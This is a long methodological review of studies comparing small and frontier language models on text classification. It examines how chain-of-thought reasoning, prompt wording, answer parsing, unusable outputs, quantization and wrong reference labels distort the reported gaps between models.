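Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks such as irony than on objective ones such as news topics. The size of the largest gains supports this, but chain of thought helps seven of the nine models on news and only four on irony. It also helps only four on film reviews, which they class as subjective.

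The paper describes typical gains of 1 to 3% for large models from chain of thought and self-consistency, but the median change across its five large models and five tasks is only 0.1 points with chain of thought and 0.5 with self-consistency. DeepSeek-V3.2 accounts for most of the large gains.

The comparison between small and large models also includes too few small models to establish a rule about size. Without GPT-4o-mini, whose size is undisclosed, the small group has only three models, of which two gain 7 to 8 points on average and one loses 6.

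### What changes on the sarcasm task

Llama 3.1 8B loses 10 points on sarcasm, while Qwen3-8B gains 21. We can estimate how many of the 1,400 tweets each model flagged as sarcastic from the class sizes, accuracy and macro F1, assuming that every answer contained one of the two labels. The last column applies each model's hit and false-alarm rates to a test set in which half the tweets are sarcastic.

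| Model and strategy | Tweets flagged | Sarcastic tweets caught, of 200 | Macro F1 | Accuracy on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 1,145 | 197 | 32.0 | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, chain of thought | 720 | 170 | 53.0 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 310 | 97 | 62.1 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | 800 | 192 | 52.2 | 73% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B labeled almost every tweet sarcastic. Llama labeled fewer tweets sarcastic, but reasoning greatly increased that number. Since only one tweet in seven is sarcastic, the extra false alarms lowered Llama's macro F1 more than catching nearly twice as many sarcastic tweets raised it. If half the tweets had been sarcastic, reasoning would have improved both models by 7 to 10 points. The rise in Qwen's macro F1 and the fall in Llama's therefore don't show that reasoning makes Qwen better at recognizing sarcasm and Llama worse.

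Always answering "not sarcastic" gives 85.7% accuracy. Only two results are higher, both from GPT-5.2, which scored 87.4% with graph of thoughts and 86.5% with a long chain.

### The gap and the price of closing it

The next table shows macro F1 averaged over the five tasks. Its token columns show each strategy's token use as a multiple of what the same model uses to answer directly, calculated from the benchmark's efficiency figures.

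| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | Tokens, Qwen3-8B | Tokens, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77.5 | 65.8 | 87.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chain of thought | 71.6 | 73.9 | 87.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Self-consistency | 75.4 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 8.1 | 13.0 |
| Tree of thoughts | 67.8 | 69.4 | 88.0 | 30.5 | 17.2 |
| Graph of thoughts | 74.3 | 77.3 | 88.7 | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| Bagging of cues | 66.4 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
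| Long chain of thought | not reported | 78.3 | 89.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-8B shrinks from 21.5 points with direct answers to 13.2 with chain of thought and 9.7 with self-consistency. Its lead over Llama grows from 9.8 points with direct answers to 15.5 with chain of thought. Llama therefore ranks well above Qwen with direct answers but below it with chain of thought, so a study that used only one of these methods could not show that the ranking changes.

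If Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 each use their best strategy on each task, the gap is about 2 points on film reviews and 4 on news, but 10 to 12 on the other three tasks. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from picking strategies by test score. Reasoning can remove much of the disadvantage of a poor direct answer, but a substantial gap remains on the harder tasks.

Qwen3-8B gains much more per extra token than GPT-5.2 does. On an average test set, chain of thought uses about 6,400 extra tokens for each point of macro F1 that Qwen gains. Moving from chain of thought to self-consistency takes about 112,000 more tokens for each further point. GPT-5.2 needs about 131,000 extra tokens per point with a long chain of thought and 2.4 million with self-consistency, although that last gain is only 0.4 points and could be chance. Using more tokens can also lower scores. Tree of thoughts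 raises Qwen's irony score from 44.0 to 78.7 but lowers its news score from 78.3 to 63.8.

A few solved examples can be a better use of tokens than chain of thought. On news, Qwen's direct answers reach 86.0 with four examples, compared with 83.9 for chain of thought alone. On irony, Qwen scores 60.7 with four examples, 66.1 with chain of thought, and 78.2 with both. With both methods, Qwen averages 81.0 across all five tasks, against 89.0 for GPT-5.2, the smallest gap between them in the benchmark.

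### Five runs, or fewer

Guo and colleagues state that they ran every configuration five times at a temperature of 0.9. GPT-5.2's standard deviation is 0.00 on all five tasks with self-consistency, tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same result with three strategies. Output at that temperature is random enough that five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so these figures probably come from a single run.

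The TREC results also suggest that the number of runs varied. The test set has 500 questions, so the accuracy of one run must be a multiple of 0.2%, and the average of five runs must be a multiple of 0.04%. GPT-4o-mini's 86.27% with direct answers can't be an average of five runs but is consistent with three, and its 54.90% with tree of thoughts is consistent with two. Other results, such as Qwen3-8B's 80.16%, are consistent with five. A standard deviation of zero may therefore come from a single run, so it isn't evidence that a compute-heavy strategy is stable. Even five runs wouldn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of test texts.

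The list of datasets gives 7,600 test stories for AG News, but the accuracies and token totals fit about 500. Qwen3-8B's direct answers also use about 173 tokens per tweet on irony and 28 on sarcasm, although the tweets are similar in length. The model may have run with different settings on the two tasks. If so, the irony gain isn't a clean comparison of reasoning with no reasoning, and the figures for tokens per point are rough estimates.

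### Trained reasoning and the number of labels

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, switched reasoning on and off in seven models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised F1 by an average of 0.5 points on both film reviews with two labels and product reviews with five, and by 4.3 points on short social media comments with 27 emotion labels. On the emotion task, Qwen3-32B's F1 rose from 34.7 to 41.6 with reasoning, but the model took about six times as long per text.

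This suggests that reasoning can help a small model on tasks with many labels, where Hilbig found prompted small models furthest behind. The three collections also differ in subject and length, so the number of labels may not be the cause. Huang and Wang's own explanation is that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing subtle clues, while a long chain of reasoning about a clearly positive review can give too much importance to a minor complaint.

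Their headline figure for harm, a loss of 19.9 points on film reviews, is less convincing. It comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, without examples in the prompt. With examples, both score 99.3. R1 can evidently distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so its score of 78.0 without examples probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the output.

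### Where reasoning lowers scores

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) found that GPT-4o did best when it answered directly on 4,845 financial news sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative. On the sentences where all annotators agreed, GPT-4.1 scored 0.890 macro F1 with direct answers, 0.776 with a short chain of reasoning before the label, and 0.830 with an explanation after it. An explanation that comes after the label can't have changed it, so about half of the 0.114 drop may come from the different prompt rather than the reasoning.

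FinBERT-Tone, a small model based on BERT and trained on analysts' reports, did just as well as GPT-4o on those clear sentences, scoring 0.897 against 0.895. On the sentences that divided the annotators most, it scored 0.436, while GPT-4o scored 0.561. Reasoning didn't help GPT-4o on those sentences either.

The broadest negative result comes from medicine. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, including classification, information extraction and question answering. Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o's average fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.6 points. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the reasoning chains found that models sometimes treated a patient's past illness as a current one.

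Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models lose more from step-by-step reasoning, and report a nearly perfect linear relationship ($R^2 = 0.973$) after grouping models by ability. Individual models follow the pattern much less closely. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points, although it is far weaker than GPT-4o.

Chain of thought causes smaller losses in expert annotation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the official guidelines for five tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. Chain of thought lowered the average accuracy of all four non-reasoning models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Self-consistency with five chains, tried on two of these models, added 0.2 and 0.7 points over direct answers. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were slightly more accurate than the best non-reasoning models, but few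 of the differences were statistically significant. With only 200 items per task, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of several points.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that, with guidelines in the prompt, models trained to reason scored higher on every dataset. The two studies agree that reasoning models do better and differ mainly on whether the advantage is large enough to matter. Since both compare different models, better training in general could explain some of the advantage.

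Chain-of-thought prompting also narrowed the gap on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), it raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 65.1 to 69.3 and the much larger DeepSeek-V3's from 70.6 to 71.1, reducing the gap from 5.6 to 1.8 points. As with Qwen3-8B on irony, the model that did worse when answering directly improved more.

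Across these studies, prompted reasoning adds little on average to models that already answer well, and it often lowers their scores by a point or more. For small models, the effect varies so much by model and task that it has to be tested in each case. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) still recommends step-by-step reasoning for complex tasks. It is reasonable to try this on a labelled sample, but it is not a safe default.

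Longer reasoning budgets are not a safe default either. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the token limit eightfold added at most 2.1 points for any of four model families. At a medium setting, the models used only 7 to 20% of the tokens they were allowed, so a study should report both the token limit and the number of tokens used.

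### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

Reasoning can make a filter worse in practice even when it improves accuracy. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to detect harmful text and found that reasoning improved its accuracy. But when they set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

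Raising the threshold removed fewer wrong answers with step-by-step reasoning than without it. Confidence rose as the model reasoned, which pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, as happened with DeepSeek in the comparison with Iris. Without reasoning, the wrong answers had more moderate scores.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words didn't solve the problem. On several datasets, this method caught no harmful or unsupported texts at the 1% false-alarm limit. Combining the scores from both modes worked better, keeping most of the accuracy gained from reasoning and most of the detection rate at low false-alarm limits. However, it requires running the model twice on every text, once with full reasoning.

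## Unequal settings, invalid answers and answer parsing

Reasoning can change a model's score by several points, so a study that turns it on for only one model compares settings as well as models. A comparison can also be skewed if one model gets prompt wording that suits another better, runs at lower numerical precision, or gives correct answers that the scoring program parses incorrectly.

### Prompt wording

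In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied prompt details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Accuracy differed by up to 56 points across 320 formats, according to *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026).

Swings that large may come partly from prompts that barely explain the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across the clearer ones. On AG News, though, accuracy was often higher with the minimal prompts, mainly for models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

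Mamaev and colleagues tested newer models on six concepts, including protest and terrorism, by rewording the definitions in the prompt while keeping the rules the same. Rewording changed 2 to 14% of Gemma 4 31B's labels, depending on the concept, and 2 to 15% of Qwen 3.6 27B's. For Claude Sonnet 5 the range was 1 to 14%, leaving out one concept where a batching problem distorted the result. The commercial model was about as sensitive to wording as the small ones. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show how much accuracy changed, and accuracy stays the same if as many labels become right as become wrong.

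Small changes to the format can affect small models much more than commercial ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy from each kind of change, averaged over the tests. "Padding" means adding characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase |
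|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding could therefore widen the gap between an 8-billion-parameter model and a commercial one by 15 points or more. These results are worst cases from tasks other than text classification, but they show that a harmless-looking template can put one model at a disadvantage.

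Romanou and colleagues also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any change of order, even between two nearly tied models. Other results suggest that large differences remain when prompts are reworded. In *MÖVE*, a typical model's overall score varied by 3.4 points across prompts, while the best and worst models were 24.2 points apart. Mid-ranked models swapped places, but strong models stayed clearly ahead of weak ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing the questions left rankings largely intact. Wording is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could easily explain a 2-point gap like Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Gemma 4 31B in Hilbig's benchmark.

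### Prompts tuned on one model

Researchers often improve a prompt by studying a model's mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. Another model makes different mistakes, so the same instructions may not help it and may make it less accurate. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that on ANLI, where a model decides whether one text follows from another, prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of other models by an average of 1.4%.

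*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that, on four kinds of software task, models gained 3.5 points from a prompt tuned on their own output and 1.3 points from one tuned on another model's. A difference like this would give one of two equally good models a lead of about 2 points if a study tuned its prompt on that model.

Using one untuned prompt for every model isn't necessarily fair either. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six models with five prompting methods on seven tests, mostly of reasoning and medical knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini led Qwen3 4B by 23.1 points with the standard prompt, but by only 12.8 points when each model used its best method. The best methods were picked by test score, so the gains from changing prompts are slightly overstated.

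Most of Qwen's improvement came from prompting it to reason step by step, which raised its average from 49.3% to 59.0%. The same instruction didn't help o3-mini, because it already reasons by default. With the standard prompt, only o3-mini was reasoning, even though both models received the same wording.

### Reasoning, output format and precision

Hilbig's benchmark has a similar imbalance. The models got the same task instructions but ran with different settings:

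| Models | Reasoning | Output format | Output limit, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | off | requested in the prompt | 1,024 |
| gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4-nano | medium effort | strict schema | 2,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not stated | forced tool use | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | JSON mode | 1,024 |

JSON is a text format that programs can read easily, and a schema specifies what the JSON must contain. There is no standard correction for gpt-5.5's extra reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the commercial model with settings most similar to those of the local models, and its average F1 is nearly the same as Gemma 4 31B's.

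A strict schema works by blocking any next token that would break the required format. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the model's probability $p(t)$ for an allowed token $t$ becomes:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting its reply with "The", a 30% chance of "Sports" and a 10% chance of "World". If only labels are allowed, "Sports" rises to 75% and "World" to 25%. The answer will then be a permitted label, but it may still be wrong. If the model needs to reason first, the constraint should apply only to the final answer, because otherwise it will block the reasoning.

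The lack of a schema probably didn't lower the local models' scores much in Hilbig's main comparison, because only 95 of 147,825 outputs (0.064%) across all nine models were unusable. The schema may still have influenced which permitted label a model chose, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

The local models also ran at reduced precision. Four-bit quantization divides a model's parameters into groups and rounds each parameter to one of 16 evenly spaced values across its group's range. If a group runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. For 31 billion parameters, this cuts memory from 62 gigabytes to about 16, plus some overhead, which is why Gemma 4 31B fits on a laptop.

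The rounding errors slightly change the score of every label, and are most likely to change the answer when two labels are nearly tied. Hilbig didn't run the same models at full precision, so the benchmark can't show how many points the models lost to quantization, if any. The quantized model's score is the relevant one for a researcher with the same laptop, but it makes it harder to tell whether Gemma itself is worse than Sonnet, because precision is one more difference that could explain a gap.

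Sending several texts in one request can also distort results. Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time and found that it sometimes gave a whole batch the same label. When they repeated one batch of possible fake news with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". Rewording appeared to change 22.2% of Sonnet's fake-news labels, but the whole effect came from four such batches.

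### Scoring unusable outputs

Suppose a model gives unusable outputs for 10% of items and labels 90% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if the study leaves out the failures. If they count as errors, with $u$ as the share of unusable outputs, it is:

$$\text{accuracy on all items} = (1-u) \times \text{accuracy on usable outputs} = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

A frontier model with 90% accuracy and no failures would tie with this model under the first rule and lead it by 9 points under the second.

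Counting failures as errors suits a researcher who plans to use the system as it is. If the researcher would retry failed items or pass them to a person, the test should include that step. Leaving out failures comes closer to measuring how well the model classifies, but it can overstate the accuracy of a model that fails mostly on hard items. In this example, the model would have scored between 81% and 91% if it had given a permitted label every time, depending on how many of the missing answers were right. Two models may also fail on different items, so their scores on usable outputs can be based on different sets of items.

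Hilbig leaves out unusable outputs, which makes almost no difference when models label one text at a time but matters much more with ten texts per request. In that setting, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable outputs for 72% of Mexican information requests, so its score on usable outputs would describe only about 140 of 500 items. Frontier models can have this problem too, as gpt-5.5 did on 68% of protest stories in a separate test.

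Averages can hide such failures because only a few tasks had high failure rates. Across all 34 tasks, batching changed the local models' mean F1 by −2.3 to +1.0 points when Hilbig excluded failures and by −2.5 to +1.0 points when failures counted against the model.

Studies that report F1 also have to decide which classes a failure counts against. Normally, it is one miss for the correct class. Dwivedi and Soni describe a much harsher rule in their study of AG News, where each failure counts as a miss and a false alarm for all four classes. Their published scores can't have come from that rule. With five examples in the prompt, 152 of Llama 3.3 70B's 200 replies were unusable at first, so at most 48 could be correct. Even if all 48 were correct and spread evenly over the classes, macro F1 would be only:

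$$\frac{2 \times 12}{2 \times 12 + 152 + 152} \approx 0.07$$

The paper reports 0.256, so the program must have used a milder rule.

### A parser that lost half the score

Dwivedi and Soni then changed the program that read Llama's answers. For the same replies, the share counted as unusable fell from 76% to 2%, and macro F1 rose from 0.256 to 0.785.

The paper includes the code for both parsers. The original goes through the list of labels and returns the first one that appears anywhere in the reply, ignoring case. The new parser first checks whether the reply exactly matches a label. If not, it returns the first label that appears as a separate word, and it also accepts some other spellings of "Science/Technology".

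Dwivedi and Soni say the original parser failed when Llama put its label at the end of a sentence. Their example is a long reply that ends by classifying a story as "World", but the printed code would find "World" in that sentence. Llama was also limited to 20 tokens per reply, which would probably have cut this one off before the label.

The other spellings of Science/Technology can't explain the improvement either. They are the only answers that the new parser can read and the printed original can't, so Llama would have had to label at least 148 of the 200 stories as Science/Technology to account for all 148 recovered replies. Only 51 stories belong to that class, so macro F1 could not have reached 0.785. The printed code therefore can't have caused the error, though the reported size of the error may well be right. The original program may have required an exact match, so that any extra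 word made a reply unusable.

The new parser can make a mistake that is harder to notice. The table compares both parsers with the rule Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues used, which accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one label. The replies are invented, and the results hold if the original parser checks "World" first.

| Reply | Original parser | New parser | Exactly one label |
|---|---|---|---|
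| "The category is Sports." | Sports | Sports | Sports |
| "Science Technology" | unusable | Science/Technology | unusable |
| "It covers the World Cup, so Sports." | World | World | unusable |
| "Not Business but World." | World | Business | unusable |

In the third reply, the model classifies the story correctly, but both of Dwivedi and Soni's parsers record a wrong label. The stricter rule also loses the answer, but the loss shows up in the failure rate.

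One of the paper's main findings is that Llama 3.3 70B's macro F1 fell by 27 points when the prompt included two examples. Dwivedi and Soni treat the drop as real because the new parser found a label in every reply, but it may have picked the wrong label in some of them. They also suggest that a few examples made the model write longer replies with the label inside an explanation, and the new parser is most likely to misread such replies. Some of the drop could therefore be another parsing error. Checking this would require the raw replies.

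### Using another model as the parser

A second language model can read replies that simple rules miss. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested models with 12 prompt templates on science questions. For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.92 when the models wrote their answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them.

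Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers evaluate answers. Their comparison also changed how the models answered, so better parsing may not explain the whole improvement. On mathematics problems, carefully written rules that recognised equivalent answers gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

An LLM judge is also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the prompts for judging factual answers changed models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons. When the list of labels is short and fixed, a required answer format with a strict parser is usually simpler and easier to check than an LLM judge.

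### Separating format failures from wrong labels

The most direct control is to run every model with the same constraint on its final answer. The model that scores 81% because 10 of 100 outputs are unusable can be rerun so that it can only return permitted labels. If it then reaches 90%, the format caused the 9-point gap to the frontier model. If it reaches only 83%, most of the gap remains and needs another explanation. The study should also turn reasoning on for both models or off for both, or report each model both ways.

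A study should also report the share of unusable outputs for each model and task, and give scores under both rules whenever that share isn't negligible. Testing each model with several prompts helps show whether a gap depends on wording. If one model leads by 2 points on average but the leader changes from prompt to prompt, the study hasn't shown which model classifies better.

Hilbig recommends testing models on 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases before using them on a whole collection. Researchers can use the same cases to check the parser. They should read the replies it rejected and a random sample of those it accepted, because a misread label looks like an ordinary wrong answer in the results.

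## Wrong labels, score ceilings and training-data exposure

A parser can mark a correct classification as wrong. A wrong reference label has the same effect, and no change to the prompt, settings or parser will fix it.

### Random errors shrink gaps

Take a task with two labels, where a share $e$ of the reference labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ matches the reference label if both are right or if both are wrong, so its observed accuracy is:

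$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

The observed gap between two models is therefore their true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. If 6% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 94% and 90% score 88.7% and 85.2%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.5. A perfect model would score 94%. With more labels to choose from, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label, so the gap shrinks less.

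Random errors in fewer than half the labels bring two models' scores closer together, but on average they don't change which model is ahead. The order can change if the errors follow a pattern and one model tends to make the same mistakes.

### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item. In the largest datasets, only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

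That definition includes many unclear cases. For 552 of the 725 errors in the IMDB film reviews, the workers reached no majority. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173, or 0.7% of the test set. But the count leaves out any errors that the algorithm didn't flag.

Later studies found higher error rates on harder tasks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets that test whether a model can tell if one text is factually consistent with another. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled 160 items from each dataset. When the models disagreed with the reference label, two of the researchers re-judged the item without seeing either label.

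Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, re-annotated tweets for their writers' views on topics such as abortion and feminism, using other posts by the same person that the original annotators didn't have. Many of the labels they counted as errors may therefore be reasonable readings of a single tweet, and a model that sees only that tweet can't be expected to do better.

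| Collection | What the label records | Labels judged wrong | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | topic of a message | 1.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB | sentiment of a film review | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | rating of a product | 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| PAWS | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 6.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| VitaminC | whether evidence supports a claim | 8.1% | Nahum and colleagues |
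| MNBM | whether a summary is faithful to its source | 16.9% | Nahum and colleagues |
| BEGIN | whether a chatbot's reply is faithful to its source | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| SemEval-2016 | a Twitter user's stance | 31.7% | Xiao and colleagues |

The rates for the four consistency collections are rough because each sample was small. For BEGIN, the 95% interval for the rate in the whole collection starts at 15.8%.

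Correcting such errors can change scores substantially. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42.5% of the validation items in FOLIO, a logical inference dataset, though that figure includes mistakes in the accompanying logical formulas. Models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on the corrected data.

### Learning the annotators' habits

A fine-tuned model usually learns from labels produced the same way as the test labels, so it can learn the annotators' habits along with the task. Some habits are rules the user wants, such as Walmart's practice of filing snacks under "Benefits". Others are arbitrary. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) notes that in CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, "I have no clue" is labeled with the intent "maybe".

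Some labeling habits are mistakes, and correcting them can change which model scores higher. Nahum and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a small encoder, on the original consistency labels. It was 76% accurate on the original test labels, compared with 73% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt. On the corrected labels, DeBERTa fell to 73% and GPT-4 rose to 83%, so DeBERTa went from 3 points ahead to 10 points behind.

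The original labels marked too many texts as inconsistent, and DeBERTa had learned to do the same. Of the items whose labels the experts changed, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa classified only 36% as consistent. It classified almost the same share of the other items as consistent, and the true share there was 36%.

GPT-4 still trailed at least one small model after the labels were corrected. A version of DeBERTa that had first been trained on general inference tasks stayed at 87% accuracy, 4 points above GPT-4.

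A newer example comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's dictionary sense in context. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions against three versions of the labels. One sentence described companies buying stakes in auctioned "fields". The reference label was the sense for cleared farmland, but three lexicographers all chose the sense that covers oil fields.

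| Model | Original labels | After the 2022 correction | After the 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, trained for the task | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% |

SANDWiCH leads GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the original labels but trails it by 10.4 on the latest ones. With the same change of labels, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemma 4 26B, a prompted small model, grows from 3.6 to 6.2 points. A study using the original labels would have missed more than 40% of the 6.2-point gap.

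The last column favours GPT-5.5. The lexicographers reviewed only 363 items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 versions disagreed with the label. If GPT-5.5 made the same mistake as the label, the lexicographers never saw the item, and GPT-5.5's wrong answer still counts as correct. The consistency study has the same weakness, because GPT-4 helped choose which items the experts saw.

This bias doesn't explain the whole change. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the items were chosen, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 correction, close to GPT-5.5's 3.8. The 2022 correction, made years before GPT-5.5, was already enough to put that model 5.7 points ahead of SANDWiCH.

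Better training labels can help small models too. Philippov and colleagues used language models to relabel the standard training texts, then trained a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder on the new labels. It scored 90.5% on the 2026 test labels, slightly above Gemma 4 26B. BEM, an older encoder of the same general type trained on the original labels, scored 79.7%. The newer encoder's design accounts for part of the gap between the two. The 90.5% may also be slightly too high, because GPT-5.5 influenced both the training labels and the choice of test labels to review.

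Reference labels also affect how much training data a small model seems to need. Pecher and colleagues' break-even points depend on agreement with the existing labels, so a small model may overtake a prompted one partly by learning the annotators' habits.

### When experts reject the model's answer

Experts don't always prefer the language model's answer. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert disagreed with the crowd on 14 comments and with a Qwen model on 29. In 26 of those 29, Qwen had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. The expert's notes suggest that Qwen sometimes inferred a reference to immigrants where there was none.

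In other cases, experts can't agree on which label is right. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) showed three psychology experts 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels for distorted patterns of thinking differed from the reference labels. Each expert chose GPT-4's labels about as often as the reference labels, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Their pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.11 to 0.44.

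Experts also need to know which standard to judge by. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that human annotators often relied on intuition instead of the detailed written rules, while language models followed the rules more closely. A model's answer can therefore be right under the rules even if most annotators reject it.

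In a fair check, experts would apply the codebook to every item on which the two models disagree, without knowing which model gave which answer. When the models agree, changing the label changes both scores equally, so those items can't affect the gap in accuracy. Experts should still review a random sample of them if the study also reports each model's accuracy.

### When people disagree about the label

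On subjective tasks, there may be no single correct label to recover. Let $p_i(y)$ be the share of people who would give text $i$ the label $y$. If the reference label comes from one randomly chosen person, a model does best by always giving the most common answer. Over $M$ texts, its highest possible expected accuracy is:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_y p_i(y)$$

For example, if 70% of readers consider each tweet in a set sarcastic, no model's expected score on that set can exceed 70%. Such disagreement is common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports annotator agreement (kappa) of only 0.27 on GoEmotions, a collection of comments with 27 emotion labels plus neutral, and 0.46 on HateXplain, a collection of hate speech.

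The ceiling is hard to calculate when each text has only a few annotators. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried several methods on GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions merged into seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 20% to 39%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an error rate of 38.8%, so it was at the ceiling or far from it, depending on the method. Inoshita's firm conclusion is that at least about a third of RoBERTa's errors were unavoidable.

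Agreement between people is a useful yardstick for a model, but a model can score above it. Suppose three annotators each have an independent 80% chance of choosing the correct one of two labels. Any two of them agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of texts. The majority label is correct for 89.6% of texts, so a perfect model would score 89.6% against it. A model that scores 70% against the majority label could look better than the humans, who agree with each other 68% of the time, while being less accurate than any of them. The fair comparison is between the model's agreement with individual people and those people's agreement with each other.

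Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared language models with human coders on yes-or-no tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. They labelled the texts themselves, separately and without discussing difficult cases. They then gave the same codebooks to 13 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and seven open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other.

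The models also disagreed with the coders most on texts where the coders disagreed with each other. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because when three coders split two to one on a yes-or-no question, no answer can match more than two of them. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks, which may have made them easier for language models to follow.

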